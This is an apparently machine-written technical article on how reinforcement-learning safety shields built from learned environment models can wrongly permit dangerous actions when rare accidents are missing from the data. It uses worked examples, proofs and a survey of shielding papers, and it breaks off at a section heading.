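# Unsafe permissions from rare transitions missing in learned environment models

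## How a shield built on a learned model decides what to permit

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, and over many rounds the agent comes to favour the actions that earn the most reward. Nothing in this procedure stops it from trying dangerous actions. A shield is a separate component that uses a model of the environment to work out, at every step, which actions carry too much risk of harm, and blocks them. Engineers can write the model by hand or estimate it from recorded experience. If they estimate it, the shield may approve a dangerous action because the records don't include the accident it can cause.

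Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by a long detour or by a shortcut across a slippery strip of floor beside an open pit. On average, one crossing in fifty ends with the robot in the pit. The operators have recorded 40 crossings, and all 40 ended on the far side, which happens with probability $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$. In the model they fit to these records, crossing leads to the far side with probability 1. The model has no transition from the strip to the pit, so a shield computed from it permits the shortcut. The robot earns more reward for faster deliveries, so it takes the shortcut every time. Over the next hundred deliveries, the chance of at least one fall is about 87%.

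### States, transitions and supports

The standard form for such a model is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the situation at one moment (for example, the robot is at the near edge of the strip). An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as crossing or going round. A transition is one step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a function $T$, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For each $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to 1. Most definitions add a starting state, and a reward function if the agent will learn from the same MDP.

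The support of a state and action is the set of next states that have a probability above zero:

$$\mathrm{supp}(s,a)=\{s' \in S : T(s,a,s')>0\}$$

The transition graph has an arrow for every member of every support, so it shows what can happen but not how often. In the robot's real environment, the support of "cross" contains the far side and the pit, but in the fitted model it contains only the far side.

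Real environments tend to have too many states to list, often infinitely many, so a shield usually works on an abstraction, a smaller model in which one abstract state stands for many concrete ones. An example is a grid laid over a continuous floor plan.

### The two permission rules

The older kind of shield gives a yes or no answer without regard to probability. Some states are unsafe outright, like lying in the pit. Others are dangerous because the agent may end up in an unsafe state from there whatever it does. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual computation, which runs backwards. Start with the unsafe states. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible successor already in the set. Repeat until nothing new qualifies. The states left over form the winning region $W$, and from any of them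 the agent can stay safe forever. The rule is then

$$\mathrm{Permit}(s)=\{a \in A : \mathrm{supp}(s,a)\subseteq W\}$$

so that an action passes only if every possible successor lies in $W$. This makes the shield plan ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, and possibly nothing flows out in the meantime. Their shield therefore refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93, although at that moment nothing is overflowing.

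Note that $T$ enters this rule only through its support. A one-in-a-billion successor outside $W$ blocks an action as firmly as a certain one, and in a noisy environment that can rule out nearly everything worth doing. Hence the second kind, the probabilistic shield, which tolerates a limited risk. Let $r_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $k$ steps. It equals 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For every other state $r_0(s)=0$ and

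$$r_k(s)=\min_{a\in A}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,r_{k-1}(s')$$

With a horizon of $h$ steps and a risk threshold $\varepsilon$, the rule becomes

$$\mathrm{Permit}(s)=\Big\{a\in A : \sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,r_{h-1}(s')\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

The sum is the best achievable risk after the action, on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Take $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the robot's case. The real crossing carries a risk of 0.02, so a shield with the true model blocks it. The fitted model gives a risk of 0, and the shield built on it permits the crossing. That is an unsafe permission: approval of an action that violates the safety requirement in the real environment. (Had the operators set $\varepsilon=0.05$, the crossing would meet the requirement and permitting it would be no mistake at all.)

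Tolerating some risk can help an agent learn. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance per step of pushing a simulated delivery drone off course. The shield with $\varepsilon=0$ made the drone fly all the way round a building. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the agent had more collisions in training but learned faster and ended with a higher reward.

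Versions of the rule differ in what they compare the risk to. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) permit an action if its chance of staying safe for two steps is at least 95% of the best action's chance. Under that rule, the robot's shortcut would pass even on the true model if going round is perfectly safe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use an absolute threshold instead. If no action meets it, the shield permits the safest action and any others within a small margin of it, so the agent always has a move.

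An infinite horizon is too strict for most purposes, since a small risk that recurs at every step eventually becomes a certainty. But a short horizon can miss deferred risk completely. Brorholt and colleagues built an environment in which the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small chance of slipping at each step. The final policy had no accidents with a horizon of 100 steps, but with a horizon of 75 or fewer it had an accident in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield.

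### From recorded transitions to a table of permitted actions

A learned shield starts from a record of transitions, gathered while an agent explores or taken from old logs. The simplest way to turn the record into a model is to count. If $D(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, and $D(s,a)$ is the total for that state and action, the estimate is

$$\hat T(s,a,s')=\frac{D(s,a,s')}{D(s,a)}$$

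A successor with a count of zero gets a probability of zero and drops out of the support. One common correction adds a few imaginary observations to every possible successor. With the setting that Brorholt and colleagues use for this estimator, the robot's pit would get a probability of 9/58, about 16%, and the shield would block the crossing. The catch is that somebody has to list the pit as a possible successor first. Their method assumes that the transition graph is known and only the probabilities are missing. (Other shields, including the one in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), carry a range for each probability in place of a single number.)

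Tappler and colleagues learn the graph from data rather than assuming it is known. Their algorithm arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, merges nodes whose futures are statistically indistinguishable, and turns the frequencies on the remaining branches into probabilities.

The next step is usually abstraction, although Tappler and colleagues abstract the records before they fit anything. Their test environments are grids with slippery tiles next to pits, and the abstraction discards the agent's coordinates, keeping only the type of terrain and which neighbouring tiles are pits. Where a model of the dynamics already exists, the usual method is to lay a grid over its state space. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, draw an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first can reach the second in one step.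 This can add arrows but never removes any, so a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe on the underlying states. However, it can also cause false alarms. In one of their examples, an object circles an obstacle forever without touching it, yet on a coarse grid every cell is classified as unsafe.

The safety computation then applies one of the two rules to the abstract model and produces what is essentially a table of the permitted actions in each abstract state. The table can be large. For a model of a bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues needed 520,000 cells and 19 minutes of computing, until a change of coordinates reduced this to 650 cells and 1.3 seconds.

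At runtime the shield finds the current abstract state and looks up that state's entry. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is not on the list. Many systems also repeat the whole sequence. Tappler and colleagues learned a new model and shield after every 1,000 training episodes, 30 times in all.

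If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the model has no entry for it. During training, they assume that such an action changes nothing about safety, because a stricter assumption would stop exploration. For the final shield, they propose treating every untried action as a violation. This helps with actions nobody has tried, but not with the robot's crossing, which its operators tried 40 times, so the model has an entry for it with one outcome missing.

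Latent safety filters apply the same idea to camera images, which have too many possible states to list in a table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a neural world model, which compresses each observation into a vector $z$ (the latent state) and predicts the next vector for a given action. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled examples, is negative where a failure is visible. A second network learns a safety value that satisfies, roughly, $V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\}$, where $z'$ is the predicted next vector. This value plays the same role as $W$ in a yes/no shield, and it is low if failure is already visible or if the model predicts that no action will avoid it. At runtime the filter predicts the result of the proposed action, permits it if the value there stays above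 a threshold, and otherwise switches to a backup policy trained to keep the value high. In one experiment, a robot arm lifted an open bag of sweets using a policy that tended to grip the wrong end, and the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4. The filter's training data included 150 demonstrations of spilling.

### What the guarantee rests on

A yes/no shield keeps the agent in $W$ forever if the agent starts there and, for every state and action, the model's support includes every successor that can really occur. The shield permits only actions whose modelled successors all lie in $W$. The real successors are among them, so the next state is also in $W$, where at least one action is again permitted, and the same argument applies at every later step. This guarantee holds however badly the agent is trained, but each step relies on the model's support including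 all the real successors.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game between the agent's side and the environment. The agent's side wins any play in which the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the shield "only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction". A fall into a pit that the model omits therefore does not formally count as a failure of the shield. They ask for a conservative abstraction and assume that one is available. This is reasonable for a water tank, where the pumps and pipes limit the flow, but with a learned model it is an assumption about the data. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues say that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that a shield cannot prevent harm arising from something the model fails to capture. Nakamura and colleagues limit their assurance to the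 data used for the world model and the failure classifier, and even that holds only in theory, if training finds the optimal value function.

A probabilistic shield guarantees only that after each permitted action some continuation exists with a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ over the horizon. It doesn't hold the risk of the whole run to that limit, because the rule ignores risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four steps, where a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster each time and the requirement allows 10% in total. The shield permits the risky action at every step, since the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times runs a risk of $1-0.9^4$, about 34%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee an overall limit on risk and permit as much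 as possible. These limitations apply even with a perfect model. With a learned model, the probabilistic shield also needs roughly correct probabilities, so it may permit a dangerous action if the hazard appears in the records less often than it should, while a yes/no shield would still block the action.

A learned shield can still be useful in practice. Tappler and colleagues found that on mid-sized grids where the direct route ran past pits, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed roughly twice as long. On another type of grid, the shield made hardly any difference. On the largest grid of the first type, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training. The researchers suspected that the learned models had not captured enough of the safety-relevant behaviour, but left a closer investigation to future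 work.

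## How a missing transition turns into an unsafe permission

A driverless van at a junction can take a short route or a long one. On the short route, it hits ice with probability 0.002 per trip, and then crashes whatever it does. The long route is safe. The safety requirement allows a crash risk of at most 0.001, so a probabilistic shield with the true model blocks the short route and permits the long one.

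Suppose the shield's model comes from 500 recorded trips on the short route. The probability that none of them hit ice is $0.998^{500}$, about 37%. In that case, the estimated risk is zero and the shield permits the route. Even one recorded crash would raise the estimate to 1/500, or 0.002, and the shield would block the route.

With 2,000 trips, the shield usually blocks the short route. The expected number of crashes is four, but about 24% of the time the records contain two or fewer. The estimate is then at or below 0.001, and the shield still permits the route.

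| Recorded trips | Chance of no recorded crash | Chance of some crashes, but too few | Chance that the shield permits the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37% | 0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 27% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 22% | 24% |
| 5,000 | below 0.01% | 7% | 7% |

Going from 500 to 1,000 trips makes the mistake slightly more likely, because one crash in 1,000 trips puts the estimate exactly at the limit, and the shield accepts that. (With 999 trips, one crash would be enough to block the route, and the chance of a mistake would be only 14%.)

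Once the shield permits the short route, the van will tend to use it, because it is faster. In 1,000 crossings, the chance of at least one crash is about 86%. The van's own learning is a weak safeguard. Until the first crash it has no evidence against the short route, and even afterwards, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid the route only if the penalty for a crash is more than 500 times the reward gained per trip from the shortcut. Shielding can also weaken this learning, because an agent receives no penalty for actions that the shield blocks and so may never learn to avoid them. In most of the experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shielded learning produced final policies with more unsafe behaviour than unshielded learning did.

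The problem grows with the number of places where the records can be wrong. On a road network with 20 such junctions and 500 recorded trips at each, the shield would permit about seven of the icy short routes on average and block the other 13. The van would therefore take shortcuts only where no ice appeared in the records.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested shields that take the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The tests used two versions each of a media streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shielded agents frequently fell short of the required probability of staying safe, though they often earned high rewards. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes and averaged over three repetitions.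 A test that small would not detect a difference like the van's, between risks of 0.001 and 0.002, so the shortfalls must have been much larger.

### Why omissions only add permissions to a yes/no shield

In a yes/no shield, missing transitions always push the error in the same direction, and this has a short proof. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The winning region $W$ is the largest set $X$ that satisfies

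$$X=\{s\in S\setminus U : \mathrm{supp}(s,a)\subseteq X \text{ for some } a\in A\}$$

It is called the greatest fixed point of the right-hand side, since putting $W$ in for $X$ gives $W$ back. To compute it, start with $X_0=S$ and apply the right-hand side again and again:

$$X_{n+1}=\{s\in S\setminus U : \mathrm{supp}(s,a)\subseteq X_n \text{ for some } a\in A\}$$

Each round can remove states but never add any, so with finitely many states the sequence settles down, and the set it settles on is $W$. (This is the backward computation from the previous section, seen from the other side: there the unsafe set grew, and here the safe set shrinks.)

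Let $\widehat{\mathrm{supp}}$ be the support in the learned model, and assume that for every state and action it is a nonempty subset of the true support. Let $\hat X_n$ and $\hat W$ be the sets that the same computation produces on the learned model. We claim that $X_n\subseteq\hat X_n$ in every round.

At the start both sets equal $S$, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds in round $n$, and take any state $s$ in $X_{n+1}$. This state is not unsafe, and it has an action $a$ with $\mathrm{supp}(s,a)\subseteq X_n$. Then

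$$\widehat{\mathrm{supp}}(s,a)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(s,a)\subseteq X_n\subseteq\hat X_n$$

so $s$ is also in $\hat X_{n+1}$. The claim therefore holds in every round, and $W\subseteq\hat W$.

The same argument applies to permissions. If the true shield permits $a$ in $s$, then $\mathrm{supp}(s,a)\subseteq W$, hence $\widehat{\mathrm{supp}}(s,a)\subseteq\hat W$, and the learned shield permits it too. So omitted transitions can only add permissions. Swapping the two models in the proof shows that invented transitions can only remove permissions.

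Without the assumption that every action keeps a successor, the rule would permit any action that nobody has tried, because such an action has an empty set of successors and the empty set is a subset of every set. Designers avoid this by filling in a successor, and the result depends on which one they choose. In the final shield that Tappler and colleagues propose, untried actions count as violations, so a gap in the data removes a permission. During training, they instead add a loop back to the same state, which has the opposite effect. Under a yes/no rule, the loop would make every state with an untried action count as safe, unless the state is itself a violation, because the model implies that the agent can stay there forever by repeating that action.

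The proof applies directly to the method in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers divide a continuous state space into cells. Computing the transitions between cells exactly is undecidable, so they simulate from a sample of points in each cell instead. Every transition they find this way is real, but they may miss some. Their shield can therefore be more permissive than the exact shield on the same cells, but never stricter. They accept that this rules out hard guarantees. In their experiments, a moderate number of samples was enough to produce statistically safe controllers.

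Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, extend the shield's guarantee to agents that cannot observe their exact state. The guarantee holds even if the model contains transitions that cannot occur, as long as it includes every real one. With weaker assumptions about the model, they say, hard guarantees are in general impossible. Their formal definition is correct, but the sentence that introduces their theorem reverses the inclusion, and anyone who followed it would build a model that may omit real transitions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also allows extra transitions in the model but no missing ones.

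This one-sidedness holds only for requirements to avoid something. If the agent must also reach a goal, Carr and colleagues require the model to have exactly the right transitions, since an extra transition can also cause a wrong permission. Suppose a road is a dead end, but the model contains an invented exit that leads to the goal. The shield would permit the van to enter, although it can never reach the goal that way.

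The damage also depends on how permissive the shield is meant to be. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation would then have nonzero probability whatever the agent did afterwards. With a complete model, this spares the agent needless restrictions. If a transition is missing, the shield permits every action that is dangerous only because of that transition. A stricter shield might happen to block some of these actions. The grid shields that Brorholt and colleagues compute in their 2024 paper are also the most permissive possible.

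### When a probabilistic shield errs the same way

For probabilistic shields the direction of the error depends on which successor is missing. Suppose an action leads to successor $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $r_i$ be the lowest achievable risk from there over the remaining steps. The true risk of the action is $R=\sum_i p_i r_i$. If the records contain no transition to successor $j$, the estimated probabilities of the others still have to sum to 1, so each is on average $p_i/(1-p_j)$. With these values the estimated risk is

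$$R_{-j}=\frac{1}{1-p_j}\sum_{i\neq j}p_i r_i$$

This is the average risk of the remaining successors. Since $R=p_j r_j+(1-p_j)R_{-j}$, the error is

$$R-R_{-j}=p_j\,(r_j-R_{-j})$$

The omission therefore lowers the estimated risk if and only if the missing successor is riskier than the average of the remaining successors. At the junction, the ice has a risk of 1 and the alternative has a risk of 0, so the estimate drops by the full 0.002.

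If the missing successor is safer than the average of the rest, the estimated risk goes up, and the shield may block an action that meets the requirement. For rare transitions, this overestimate is small. Leaving out a perfectly safe successor multiplies the estimated risk by $1/(1-p_j)$, which is an increase of about 0.2% when $p_j=0.002$ and will hardly ever change a decision. Leaving out a hazardous successor of the same probability, however, can reduce the estimate to zero.

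Over several steps, the risks $r_i$ also come from the incomplete model, so errors can build on each other. Suppose the learned model's only error is that some successors are missing, and that each missing one is at least as risky as the average of those that remain, whatever the number of steps left. Then no estimated risk is too high. With no steps left, the estimates are exact. With $k$ steps left, the calculation uses risks for $k-1$ steps that are correct or too low, and leaving out such a successor cannot raise the average. A missing unsafe successor always meets this condition because its risk is 1, the maximum.

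Lower estimated risks lead to more permissions if the shield compares each action with a fixed limit. If it compares actions with each other, underestimating one action's risk can also make it block a safer action. Tappler and colleagues use a rule that permits an action if its chance of staying safe is at least 95% of the best action's chance. Suppose an agent has two actions, with true chances of 0.90 and 0.92. With these values, the shield permits both, since 0.90 is more than 95% of 0.92. If the first action's hazard is missing from the records, so that its estimated chance is 1, the threshold rises to 0.95. The shield then blocks the second action, and the agent must take the more dangerous one.

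Brorholt and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2026 experiments, although uneven data caused it rather than a missing transition. In a simulated aircraft task, the agent had to keep its distance from another plane. Some of their shields assumed the worst where data was scarce, so an imperfect route that the agent had often flown seemed safer than routes it had hardly explored. These shields then forced the agent to stay on that route, even if a safer one existed.

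### How the error reaches earlier decisions

A missing transition at the junction causes a yes/no shield to wrongly permit only one action. The long route is safe, so the junction belongs to the winning region with or without the ice, and the rest of the computation doesn't change. The same is true whenever the state with the missing transition has another action that is truly safe.

Suppose instead that the ice is on an expressway bridge with no exit or stopping place before it. Once the van joins the expressway, it has to cross the bridge, so a shield with the true model must stop it at the slip road. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it gets there. The backward computation starts from the crash and works back one state at a time. Crossing the bridge can lead to a crash, so the expressway is outside the winning region,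 and the shield blocks the slip road.

If the model has no transition from the bridge to a crash, this chain never starts. The expressway counts as safe in the model, and the shield permits every action that leads there. With 30 slip roads, one missing transition produces 31 unsafe permissions, one for each slip road and one for driving on across the bridge. Under the probabilistic rule, with the same crash probability of 0.002, joining the expressway has a true risk of 0.002 but an estimated risk of zero, so the shield again permits it at every slip road.

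The records from the slip roads may be flawless. Thousands of vans may have joined the expressway, all without incident, because the danger lies elsewhere. Someone who checked the model at the point where the shield gives the wrong permission would find every probability correct.

Once the van is on the expressway, it has no safe action left, even if a weather service reports the ice and the operators correct the model at once. Under the corrected model, driving on breaks the limit, but the van has no alternative. A strict shield would permit no action at all. The shield in the 2026 paper by Brorholt and colleagues would fall back on the least risky action, which here is crossing the bridge. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always permits at least one action, but the proof relies on the shield never leaving the winning region of its own model, and the van is already outside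 that region under the corrected model.

An agent can also get into this position if the shield doesn't look far enough ahead. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that analyses each decision while the agent is still on its way to it, and warns that the agent might end up where every available action has a high probability of violating the requirement. A longer lookahead would help in that case, but not in the van example, because the danger is missing from the model.

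### Missing edges, underweighted edges and absent states

Three faults in a learned model affect different shields and need different repairs. An edge here is an arrow in the transition graph.

A missing edge means that the model contains both the junction and the ice but has no arrow from the junction to the ice. The model may include the ice because vans have hit it on another road. This fault causes errors in both yes/no and probabilistic shields. However, the shield still has an entry for the ice, so if braking gently would avoid most crashes, a shield that looks up the current state could permit only that action once the van reached the ice. More data will often turn a missing edge into an observed one, but as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a count of zero never proves that a transition is absent without further assumptions, such as a minimum probability for every transition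 that exists.

An underweighted edge is present in the learned model but has too low a probability. It can cause a probabilistic shield, but not a yes/no shield, to permit an unsafe action. With 2,000 recorded trips at the junction, this fault accounts for 22 of the 24 percentage points, and a yes/no shield would have blocked the short route in all of those cases.

If the transition graph is known, only the weights can be wrong, and the imaginary observations from the 2026 paper by Brorholt and colleagues can offset those errors. With these observations, the van's estimated risk after 500 crash-free trips would be 9/518, about 1.7%, and the shield would block the short route. But any route where a crash is possible, however unlikely, would need nearly 9,000 crash-free trips before its estimated risk fell to 0.001.

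When a state is absent, the model has no ice anywhere. For example, the software that records the trips might describe road surfaces only as dry or wet. Imaginary observations can't fix this, because ice isn't on the list of states. Even the version of the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that starts without a transition graph takes that list as given. It can allow for an unseen step from the junction, but only to a state on the list.

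An absent state also leaves open what the shield should do when the van gets there. In the algorithm by Tappler and colleagues, the learned model moves along with the agent. After each step it goes to a successor whose label matches what the agent observes, and the algorithm has no instruction for the case where no such successor exists. (In this design a missing edge causes the same difficulty.)

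In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent's side wins any play in which the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield then moves to what they call a paradise state. The shield permits every action that leads to a winning state, and every action from the paradise state does, so the van would be on the ice with no restrictions. They note that such an event shows that the model is wrong, so a designer could use it to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop. On the short route the alarm would come too late, because the van crashes whatever it does once it has hit the ice.

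## Where the transition is lost: data collection, model fitting and abstraction

The delivery robot's operators missed the pit by bad luck, because 40 crossings in a row happened to go well. Careful operators can miss it however many crossings they record. Suppose the strip is wet on one day in five, a crossing on a wet day ends in the pit 10% of the time, and dry crossings are safe. Averaged over all days, the risk is still one in fifty. But if the operators send the robot across only on dry days, they can record 100,000 crossings without a fall, and their model will have no transition to the pit. (Any calculation of how many observations would rule out a hazard assumes that conditions during recording match those during use.)

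Recording whether the floor is wet would help, because crossing a wet floor would then be an untried action in the model, and a shield that treats untried actions as violations would block it. Without that record, wet and dry crossings share one entry in the model, which gives crossing a risk of zero.

### Records without accidents

When a safety driver brakes just before a van hits an obstacle, the data contain no collision. The log shows that the van approached the obstacle and stopped. Unless the log also shows who braked, the fitted model will treat the stop as a normal result of continuing toward the obstacle.

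*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduced IOALERGIA, the algorithm Tappler and colleagues use to learn their models. The paper sets two conditions on the data, and safe operation tends to break both. Every action must keep being chosen, however long the recording goes on. The length of a recording also must not depend on what happens in it, so a recording can't stop because of a failure. The exception is a failure that has its own label and from which the system cannot recover, such as a robot lying in a pit.

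Training episodes often stop at the first accident. This loses no data about the pit itself, but it leaves fewer records from everywhere beyond it. If 900 of 1,000 episodes end in a pit near the start, only 100 reach the rest of the route. A hazard there with a 1% chance of occurring in each episode that reaches it would then be missing from the records about 37% of the time. If all 1,000 episodes got through, the chance of missing it would be about 0.004%. Stopping early also hides possible recoveries. If the log ends when the van starts to skid, we can't tell from it whether gentle braking would have prevented the crash.

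Researchers can collect failure data by causing failures on purpose. For a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 runs with random steering and kept recording through collisions. This works in simulation, or where failures do little harm, such as spilling sweets, but not with a van on a public road. Without such data, a world model may predict safe outcomes for dangerous actions that its training never covered.

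### Meeting the hazard before blocking it

Tappler and colleagues start without a model. Their first shield permits every action, and the agent explores while the software records traces, which are the sequences of states, actions and rewards in each episode. They tested this on 24 gridworlds, in three layouts and eight sizes. On slippery tiles, the agent may slide in a direction it didn't choose, possibly into a pit. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a fall, which ends the episode, and loses half a point for every step. The software fits each new model to all the traces collected so far, not just the latest 1,000.

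The researchers report the number of falls only as curves, so any comparison is rough. The shield helped in only two layouts, a zigzag past pits and a grid with walls. In these, shielded and unshielded agents fell about equally often on the three smallest grids, and shielded agents fell less often on average on the larger ones. On the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not done so after 30,000.

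The agents made these gains only after many falls. On the fourth-smallest zigzag grid, the average return of both kinds of agent started at about −100, the penalty for a fall, so nearly every early episode ended in a pit. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent "needs to experience some safety violations". The learned model represents a pit only as the recorded result of a move, so it can't include falls until the agent has fallen.

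On very slippery tiles, it doesn't take long to record a few falls. A hazard with a probability of 0.002 takes 500 attempts on average to appear once, and the shield permits all of them. Even with the correct probability, the shield would still permit the action, because it blocks only actions that are at least 5% less safe than the best one. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn to avoid frequent hazards, but they don't test it on rare ones.

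Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, also rebuild the shield during training, but they learn a deterministic automaton. It represents chance only as moves by the environment that the software can observe, such as a slip after the robot's own move. The researchers removed all other randomness from their test tasks. If the records contain no slip in some state, the model treats a slip there as harmless by sending it to an extra state that counts as safe. They chose this so that the shield would not block actions without evidence.

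Their learner is a variant of an algorithm called RPNI, which merges two histories, treating them as leading to the same state, unless the records contradict this. If an action led to a crash after one history, the shield can then block it after the other, even if the agent has never tried it there. Early in training, however, the records contain few contradictions, and RPNI merges histories that have little in common. The researchers worried mainly that this would make safe actions look dangerous and stop the agent from exploring. They therefore merge two histories only if the records contain the same sequence of moves and outcomes after both, and that sequence exceeds a minimum length, which is higher while episodes are short.

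This requirement stops a little-explored state from being treated as harmless because of another state's record, but it also limits how far a recorded crash can serve as a warning about other states.

In all seven tasks that Waga and colleagues tested, dynamic shielding gave the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, it reduced such episodes by about 77% compared with unshielded training. On a small grid shared with a second robot that moved at random, the count fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controller avoided violations in 73% of its test episodes, against 80% for the controller trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield had also blocked useful exploration.

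Once a shield blocks an action, the agent collects no more data on it. Suppose the risk limit is 1% and an action has a true risk of 0.5%, but one of its first 20 tries ends in an accident. The estimated risk is then 5%, so the shield blocks the action and the estimate never changes. If the risk is underestimated instead, the action stays available, and the agent keeps taking it until enough accidents have occurred to correct the estimate.

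Waga and colleagues recognise that, because of this interference, the data may never contain everything RPNI needs. They argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit, provided the agent eventually tries every available action and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. In that argument, too, the agent discovers the remaining hazards by running into them.

Blocking a dangerous action can lead the shield to permit it again later. Suppose the operators fit each new model to the latest month of data, perhaps because the environment keeps changing. After a month of blocking, the new model has no entry for the dangerous action. If untried actions count as harmless, as they do in both of these methods during training, the shield permits the action again. Tappler and colleagues avoid this by keeping every trace.

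### How little an omission costs in training

Even if the records contain the accident, the fitted model may give it almost no weight. Neural networks that predict probabilities usually learn by maximising the average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If an accident has probability $p$ and the model gives it probability $q$, the average loss per recorded step, compared with a perfect model, is

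$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.000001$, the first term is about 0.0069 and the second about −0.0010, so the loss is about 0.006 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The model's estimate of the risk is 1,000 times too low, but it fits the data almost as well as before.

If the same model predicts the robot's position with a normal distribution whose mean is off by 0.11 standard deviations, the loss is also about 0.006 nats, which is half the square of the error. Correcting this error would improve the fit as much as correcting the accident's probability. The accident matters even less to the fit when the model has to reconstruct images. One of the world models that Nakamura and colleagues trained had to reconstruct colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers per image. An improvement of little more than a ten-millionth of a nat per number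 would reduce the loss as much as correcting the accident's probability.

If a model gave a recorded accident a probability of exactly zero, the loss would be infinite. Networks seldom output exact zeros, so a neural model is more likely to underweight a recorded hazard than to miss it entirely. But a shield with a risk limit of 0.0005 would permit an action with an estimated risk of one in a million, just as it would if the estimate were zero. If the records contain no accidents, zero is the best-fitting value, and further training only pushes the estimate towards it. Whether a particular network neglects a rare outcome it has data on depends on its size and training, but the average loss would hardly reveal the neglect.

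Some models can't represent the hazard however long they train. Suppose a robot on a ledge stays level 99.5% of the time and drops 10 metres the other 0.5%, and that the model must describe the drop with a single Gaussian (normal) distribution. The best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data:

$$\mu=0.005\times 10=0.05\text{ m},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{0.005\times 0.995\times 10^2}\approx 0.705\text{ m}$$

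A drop of 9 metres is then about 12.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the model gives a drop of at least that size a probability of about $3\times10^{-37}$, when the true probability is 0.005. The model also gives a 26% chance of a drop of more than half a metre, although drops that large are always 10 metres. Whether the shield goes wrong depends on the safety requirement. It blocks the ledge if any drop of more than half a metre is unsafe, but permits it if only drops of 5 metres or more are unsafe, because the estimated risk is then about one in a trillion.

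A mixture of two Gaussians could represent both outcomes. A model that predicts a single value and minimises the squared error would always predict a drop of 5 centimetres. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a latent safety filter could be more cautious if it used the worst of several sampled predictions instead of their average. This helps only if some samples contain the fall, and almost none drawn from the single Gaussian would.

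Formal guarantees for learned models can also allow such an omission. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) simulate many possible futures in a learned model and override the agent if too many contain a violation. To estimate the risk over $n$ steps to within $\epsilon$, they require the total variation distance between the real and modelled next-state probabilities to be at most $\epsilon/n$ in every state. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=20$, a model can meet this condition even if it leaves out a fatal fall that has a 0.25% probability from every state. Over 20 steps, the missed risk is about 4.9%, which is within the promised accuracy of 10 percentage points. The guarantee is correct, but a shield that must keep the risk below 1% would need a far smaller $\epsilon$ and therefore a more accurate model. Goodall and Belardinelli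 already call the condition quite strong, and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

### Merging a dangerous state with a safe one

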